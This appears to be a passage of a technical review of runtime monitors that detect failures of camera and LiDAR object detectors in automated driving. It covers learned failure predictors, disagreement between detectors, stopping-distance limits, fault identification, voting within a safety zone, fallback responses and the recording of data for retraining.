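The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues can flag an image even if no detector has boxed the missed person. It is trained on about 58,000 COCO images, labeled by whether YOLOv8 missed anyone. YOLOv8 supplies features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and DINO, a separate network, supplies a description of the whole image. The monitor converts the YOLOv8 features into one list of 64 numbers and the DINO description into another, then measures the angle between the two lists. A small angle means that YOLOv8 probably missed no one. Two random lists of this length are almost always close to a right angle apart, so unfamiliar input should trigger an alarm by default.

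Three methods that only measure how unusual an image is for YOLOv8 barely helped on ordinary photographs. YOLOv8 still missed 34.5% to 34.9% of the people in the images they accepted, compared with 15.5% in the images this monitor accepted. Most of the missed people were therefore in images that did not look unusual, and identifying those images required a monitor trained on actual failures.

It is less clear how much the outside model contributes. A monitor trained on DINO's description alone left 30.9% of people missed, so YOLOv8's features clearly matter. But Zimmermann and colleagues do not report results for a monitor trained with the same labels on YOLOv8's features alone, so the benefit could come mainly from the labels.

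In rain, snow and fog, the share of missed people fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. The monitor also has to run DINO in addition to the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the added delay to future work. None of their tests used a driving dataset.

### Reading the detector's internal activations

*TRIM*, by Yatbaz and colleagues, needs neither a second detector nor an outside model. It rests on the idea that a LiDAR detector's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass on, may change as a scene becomes harder, even if the final list of boxes looks normal. The best version works as follows:

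1. It reads 384 channels of activations from two early layers of CenterPoint.
2. For each channel, it computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame.
3. A small network receives these numbers for the last four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has missed a road user ahead.

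Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.018 and, at a setting that caught 95% of the failures, cut the false-alarm rate by 6 percentage points. These gains are small, but the last step takes only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to extract the activations.

A version with an additional layer also predicted failures half a second ahead (AUROC 0.697) about as well as it recognised current ones (0.692). Yatbaz and colleagues note that persistent errors may contribute to this, since a detector that misses a pedestrian now will often miss them in the next frame too.

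This monitor can raise an alarm when every detector returns nothing, which a comparison of boxes cannot do. However, it cannot identify the missed object. Every version that Yatbaz and colleagues tried also had to flag more than 90% of the good frames to catch 99% of the failures.

*LFA* (2026) applies a similar approach to camera detectors. Earlier monitors of this kind learned to predict mAP for each frame, but averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. *LFA* instead marks a training frame as an error if at least one labelled object has no matching box. Both *LFA* and *TRIM* depend on human labels, so they can repeat the annotators' omissions.

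None of these studies measured how often a second detector would also have failed in the cases its monitor caught. A monitor that mainly flags distant cars that the LiDAR finds anyway adds little to a disagreement alarm, even if its AUROC is high. An engineer can test for this by running both detectors and the monitor on the same labelled drives, keeping only the objects that both detectors missed, and measuring how often the monitor flags them.

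## What the vehicle can do when its boxes disagree

An alarm helps only if the car still has time to respond. For a stop line or an obstacle ahead, the alarm must go off far enough away for the car to react and brake before reaching it.

### How far ahead the warning has to come

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add the distance a car covers before it brakes to the distance it covers while braking:

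stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient, which is lower on wet roads. The table uses a reaction time of one second. Its last column is for a monitor that processes ten frames per second and raises the alarm only after five suspicious frames in a row.

| Speed | Road | Stopping distance | With a five-frame wait |
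|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | dry (f = 0.75) | 13 m | 17 m |
| 30 km/h | wet (f = 0.25) | 23 m | 27 m |
| 48 km/h | dry | 26 m | 33 m |
| 48 km/h | wet | 51 m | 57 m |

Waiting for five frames filters out brief false alarms, but a car at 48 km/h travels 6.7 metres in that time. The braking part of the formula is optimistic. On a dry road it implies a deceleration of about 7 m/s², which is closer to an emergency stop than to the comfortable stop Vassilev and colleagues describe. With gentler braking at 3 m/s², a car travelling at 48 km/h would need about 43 metres in all.

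### Five detectors and a stop sign

Vassilev and colleagues used the stopping distance to judge five camera detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and three detectors of the DETR family, all trained on COCO. In a driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h. At each distance, the software took every detector's score for the sign, counted scores below 0.2 as 0, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the five. Disagreement here therefore means spread in the scores, and the positions of the boxes play no part. An approach was safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and stayed above that level. (The formula gives 25.84 metres for the same conditions, but the difference is too small to matter.)

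The study covered 972 scenarios with different weather, light and obstructions, then 1,056 harsher ones. Fog and a low sun caused the most problems. Many approaches went well, but the paper gives no count of them and includes detailed descriptions of only a handful of failures. The study can therefore show how disagreement develops during a failure, but not how often an alarm based on disagreement would be right.

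In Experiment 117 the weather was clear, but a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The mean score was almost zero at 25.55 metres from the sign and passed 0.75 at about 13.5 metres. The detectors diverged only between 25.55 and about 10 metres. At 48 km/h a car covers 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time, so it would have been at the sign by the time it began to brake.

The warning came so late because the detectors could not disagree much until one of them found the sign. Scores can't be negative, so when their mean is near zero, they must all be near zero. If one detector then gives 0.9 and the other four still give 0, the mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation rises to 0.36.

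Experiment 438 also took place in clear weather, but the researchers had altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. Between about 44 and 35 metres, the mean was about 0.65 and the spread was wide. At 31.55 metres, the mean fell to about 0.15 and the spread narrowed because the detectors agreed on a low score. At the 25.55-metre limit, the mean was still only 0.40. An alarm based on the current frame alone would have gone off early and then cleared just before the limit. If the alarm had stayed on after it first went off, the car would have had 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to spare before the limit.

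In a scenario with heavy rain, fog and a tree partly covering the sign, the five scores differed widely for almost the whole approach, so an alarm would have come in time.

Vassilev and colleagues also made two test runs with a real car and a human driver while a person partly blocked the sign. In the slower run, at up to 16 km/h, the mean score dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign and the spread widened. The mean recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. In the faster run, at 40 km/h, all five scores stayed near zero from 39 metres to the stopping distance of 19 metres, and the mean passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. A disagreement alarm would have worked in the slower run but come too late in the faster one.

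The paper treats a low mean score with a low spread as evidence that the whole system has failed. This works in an experiment, where the researchers know that there is a stop sign. On an ordinary street, five detectors also agree on a score near zero wherever there is no stop sign, which is almost everywhere.

### Which detector to believe

If the alarm does come in time, the software still has to decide which boxes to use. Two detectors can reveal a conflict but cannot resolve it. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, give a limit for larger groups. Suppose the software compares n detectors in pairs, and two faulty detectors may agree because they make the same mistake. It can be certain of identifying k faulty detectors only if

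k ≤ (n − 1) / 2

With three or four detectors, the vehicle can identify one faulty detector, and with five it can identify two. If four detectors split two against two, either pair could be wrong.

The number of faults a system is guaranteed to identify also depends on the comparisons it makes. Antonante and colleagues monitored Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They compared the outputs of its camera, LiDAR and radar detectors and of the module that merges them. For each of the six pairs of outputs, three tests checked whether both contained the same number of obstacles, whether matched obstacles were within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether matched obstacles had the same class. The next table shows how many simultaneous faults these 18 tests are guaranteed to identify.

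| Assumption about the tests | Faults identified with certainty |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever anything it checks is faulty | up to 5 |
| A test may pass if everything it checks is faulty | up to 3 |
| A test may pass even if only one thing it checks is faulty | none |

The last assumption is the realistic one for a test that counts obstacles. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian and reports a false one elsewhere, its count still matches the LiDAR's.

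Even without a guarantee, the software can make an informed guess about which faults are present. Antonante and colleagues trained a probabilistic model on simulated scenes, and it correctly judged 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. A fixed ranking, which always attributed the fault to the sensor that the designers trusted less, reached 92.4%. Both figures make the methods look better than they are, because most of the possible faults are absent at any given moment. The probabilistic model recognised only 67% of the faults that were present. It was also less accurate at detecting whether anything was wrong, at 77% against 89% for a rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed.

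Comparing different kinds of sensor can give an earlier warning than comparing five camera detectors. In another simulated scene, the radar detected a deer crossing the road, but the camera detector did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s (30 km/h) and would have needed 1.4 seconds of braking to stop.

The alarm stopped as the car got closer, although the danger had grown. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and the LiDAR both missed it, so the outputs matched again. The alarm resumed when the deer re-entered the radar's field of view. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that assumes an obstacle has probably not vanished just because it has left the field of view. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the warning came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false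 alarms. Since every run included the deer, the lack of false alarms is weak evidence about how often they would occur on an ordinary drive.

The same framework can compare a detector's output with its own earlier output, for example to catch an object whose class keeps changing. One rule requires that an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 still be classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in the next five frames. This check needs only one detector, and it can raise an alarm even if the box hardly moves.

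### Voting only on objects near the car's path

A car that responded to every conflict would respond constantly, because its sensors have different ranges and fields of view. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, therefore compare detectors only within an area around the car that they call the Safe Zone:

1. The software calculates the zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions.
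2. It ignores all objects outside the zone.
3. It compares the class, distance and box size of the remaining objects across the detectors.
4. If the differences exceed limits from a hazard analysis, it raises an alarm and excludes the deviating detector from the combined result.

The size of the zone determines how early the alarm can come. At 48 km/h on a dry road, the braking distance is 12.4 metres. If the zone extended only that far, the alarm would come 13 metres too late for a car that takes a second to react. The zone has to cover the reaction and braking distances, plus the distance the car travels while the monitor waits for confirmation. The software must also locate objects correctly, because it never compares the two detectors' boxes for a pedestrian if both wrongly place that pedestrian outside the zone.

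A more serious weakness is that the voting rule can discard a real object. The software passes on an object in the zone only if a majority of detectors confirm it. If a LiDAR detector finds a pedestrian at night and two camera detectors miss them, the software drops the pedestrian from the combined result. It would be safer to vote only on an object's class or exact position, and to keep any credible object in the car's path until the car has resolved the conflict.

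Aslam and colleagues tested the comparison in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. They blocked the road with a box that had a picture of a car on it. The camera detector classified the box as a truck, while the LiDAR detector returned no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. The test had only two detectors, so it did not involve a majority vote. It did not need one, because the box was a real obstacle and stopping was right whichever detector's output the car used.

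### Disagreement that would not change the plan

Even near the vehicle, many disagreements are harmless. If a parked van hides the front half of a car, one detector may box only the visible part while another estimates the whole car. The boxes differ a lot, but a vehicle passing the visible end would steer the same way in either case.

A misaligned sensor can also make correct detections disagree. If a camera points one degree too far to the left, objects 10 metres away shift by 17 centimetres relative to the LiDAR, and objects 50 metres away by 87 centimetres. Every object shifts in the same direction, which distinguishes misalignment from an error in detecting a single object. The remedy is to recalibrate the camera, and a sudden stop would not help.

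Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, propose acting on uncertainty only if resolving it would improve the car's plan. Their system, SIGMA, decides when a car should ask a large vision-language model in the cloud for help. It does not compare boxes from several detectors. Instead, one detector predicts a variance for each box, and a low score marks an object that the detector may not know. The decision then takes five steps:

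1. The software enlarges every obstacle to cover its likely positions.
2. It plans a path around the enlarged obstacles and calculates the cost of this plan, which rises with deviations from the intended route and with strong or abrupt control movements.
3. It generates plausible scenes by shifting the obstacles within their predicted uncertainty, and calculates the cost of the best plan for each.
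4. It averages the relative savings to get the expected gain.
5. It asks the cloud model if the expected gain outweighs the cost and delay, and if the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

The formula for the expected gain is

expected gain = average of (cost with enlarged obstacles − cost in plausible scene) / cost with enlarged obstacles

Suppose the planner's cost function assigns 10 to the cautious plan, and 10, 10 and 7 to the best plans for three equally likely scenes. As fractions of the cautious plan's cost, the savings are 0, 0 and 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.1. If all three best plans are also assigned 10, the gain is 0 and the car does not send a query, however uncertain the boxes are.

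The first step can enlarge the box considerably. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres both lengthways and sideways, the box needs a margin of about 67 centimetres on every side to cover 95% of the plausible positions. This margin is only as reliable as the predicted variance, which had a moderate correlation of 0.41 with the actual error on KITTI.

In a simulation with a 110-metre route and four stationary objects of unknown types, the car took 25.9 seconds without the cloud model, 24.1 seconds when it sent the model a request every five seconds, and 22.4 seconds with SIGMA, which made two requests instead of four. Chen and colleagues report finishing times up to 26.2% shorter with moving obstacles. All the driving tests took place in a simulator.

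An engineer could apply the same idea to disagreement by treating each detector's boxes as one plausible scene and planning for each. Suppose a car needs one metre of clearance to pass a pedestrian at its current speed. If one detector's box leaves 1.2 metres and another's leaves 0.8, the car has to slow down in the second scene but not in the first. The same 40-centimetre difference between boxes would not change the plan if the pedestrian were on the far pavement.

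A safety monitor would need a different formula, though. Chen and colleagues measure how much the car could gain by being less cautious, averaged over scenes. A scene where even the cautious plan is not cautious enough lowers that average, when it should trigger an alarm. A monitor should instead check whether the current plan would be dangerous in any plausible scene. Their scenes also contain only the obstacles that the detector found, so they omit any pedestrian it missed.

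### From a wider berth to a full stop

The mildest response to a relevant disagreement is to drive on but plan around a larger obstacle. The software can use the smallest box that encloses all the detectors' boxes for the object. For the earlier lorry, where one detector boxed only the cab and another only the trailer, this box fits the whole lorry. In other cases, it can mark free space as occupied. If the software wrongly treats two pedestrians as one object, the enclosing box also fills the gap between them. On a narrow street, one stray box could leave the planner no way past.

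Slowing down gives the detectors more time. At 30 km/h on a dry road, a car stops in 13.1 metres, slightly less than the distance at which the five detectors found the sign behind the ambulance. A car that had already slowed to that speed could have stopped in time, but only barely. Disagreement would not have prompted it to slow down early enough, because the detectors agreed until it was too late. The ambulance would have been a better reason to slow down, since a car can do so whenever something large blocks its view of a junction.

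Handing control to a person takes longer. Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of up to 8 seconds when an automated system disengages. A car at 48 km/h travels 107 metres in 8 seconds, and with a reaction that slow, even the seven-second warning of the deer would have been too short. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, the person is a remote operator who receives camera images and LiDAR data from several vehicles. The operator can change a vehicle's driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer it remotely or send someone to it. This suits a stopped car whose software cannot find a way to continue, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

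If the conflict persists, the car can carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The Dependability Cage has an intermediate stage in which the car switches to a simpler program when a separate monitor flags a scene as unlike the training data. The program groups laser points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. It does not depend on training data, so it should not share the neural networks' gaps. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch, and the simpler program makes it no easier to detect an object that returns only a few laser points.

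Stopping suddenly risks a rear-end collision. If a car brakes hard at 48 km/h and the driver behind takes one second to react before braking equally hard, the second car needs a gap of at least 13.4 metres to avoid hitting the first. Most alarms are false when errors are rare, so a car should not make an emergency stop for a disagreement if slowing down or giving the object more room would be enough. But once it is braking for a credible obstacle, it should not release the brakes as soon as the alarm clears, because in both Experiment 438 and the deer scene the signal disappeared while the danger remained.

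### Using disagreement after the drive

A disagreement that does not justify braking may still be worth recording for review after the drive, when a false alarm uses only storage and a reviewer's time. In the earlier example with 100 errors among 100,000 detections, a reviewer who checks the 5,085 flagged detections finds 90 errors, compared with about five in the same number of randomly chosen detections.

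The sensors in Aslam and colleagues' project produce about 33 gigabytes of data per kilometre, so the vehicle has to record selectively. When the monitors raise an alarm, they start recording and store the sensor data with the conflicting outputs. Developers can then label these scenes and use them for training.

The most useful frames to save may be the ones from just before the alarm. In Experiment 117, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was about 25 metres away. If the car always keeps the last few seconds in memory and saves them when the alarm goes off, a labeller who sees the sign in the later frames can also mark it in the earlier ones. Developers can then use the disagreement to find some of the errors that all the detectors shared moments earlier. For objects that no detector ever finds, the training set also needs frames chosen at random.

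In a second car-park test, the monitor for unfamiliar scenes raised an alarm for a person lying in the road. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the detector on the recording. In a repeat run, the detector recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Both runs used the same kind of scene in the same place, so the result does not show whether the detector would recognise people lying on other roads.

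Retraining can also make disagreement a weaker signal of uncertainty. If every detector learns from the same selected frames, the detectors will probably share more of their errors, as Gottschalk and colleagues' networks did. Developers can reduce this risk by giving some frames to only one detector and measuring shared errors again after each round of training.

Recordings are useful only if a company acts on them. Antonante and colleagues note that the US National Transportation Safety Board named an inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor in the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

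Antonante and colleagues also find that car safety standards leave much of this unspecified. They say ISO 26262 covers electronic systems more than algorithms, while ISO 21448 addresses unexpected operating conditions and offers high-level advice on development. Aslam and colleagues object that both standards assume complete specifications, which nobody can write for recognising pedestrians from pixels in every posture and light. UL 4600, a standard for highly automated vehicles, requires evidence of safety but does not prescribe a method. The evidence for a disagreement alarm would have to include how many dangerous errors it catches, how often it gives a false alarm, and how far the vehicle is from the obstacle when the warning comes.
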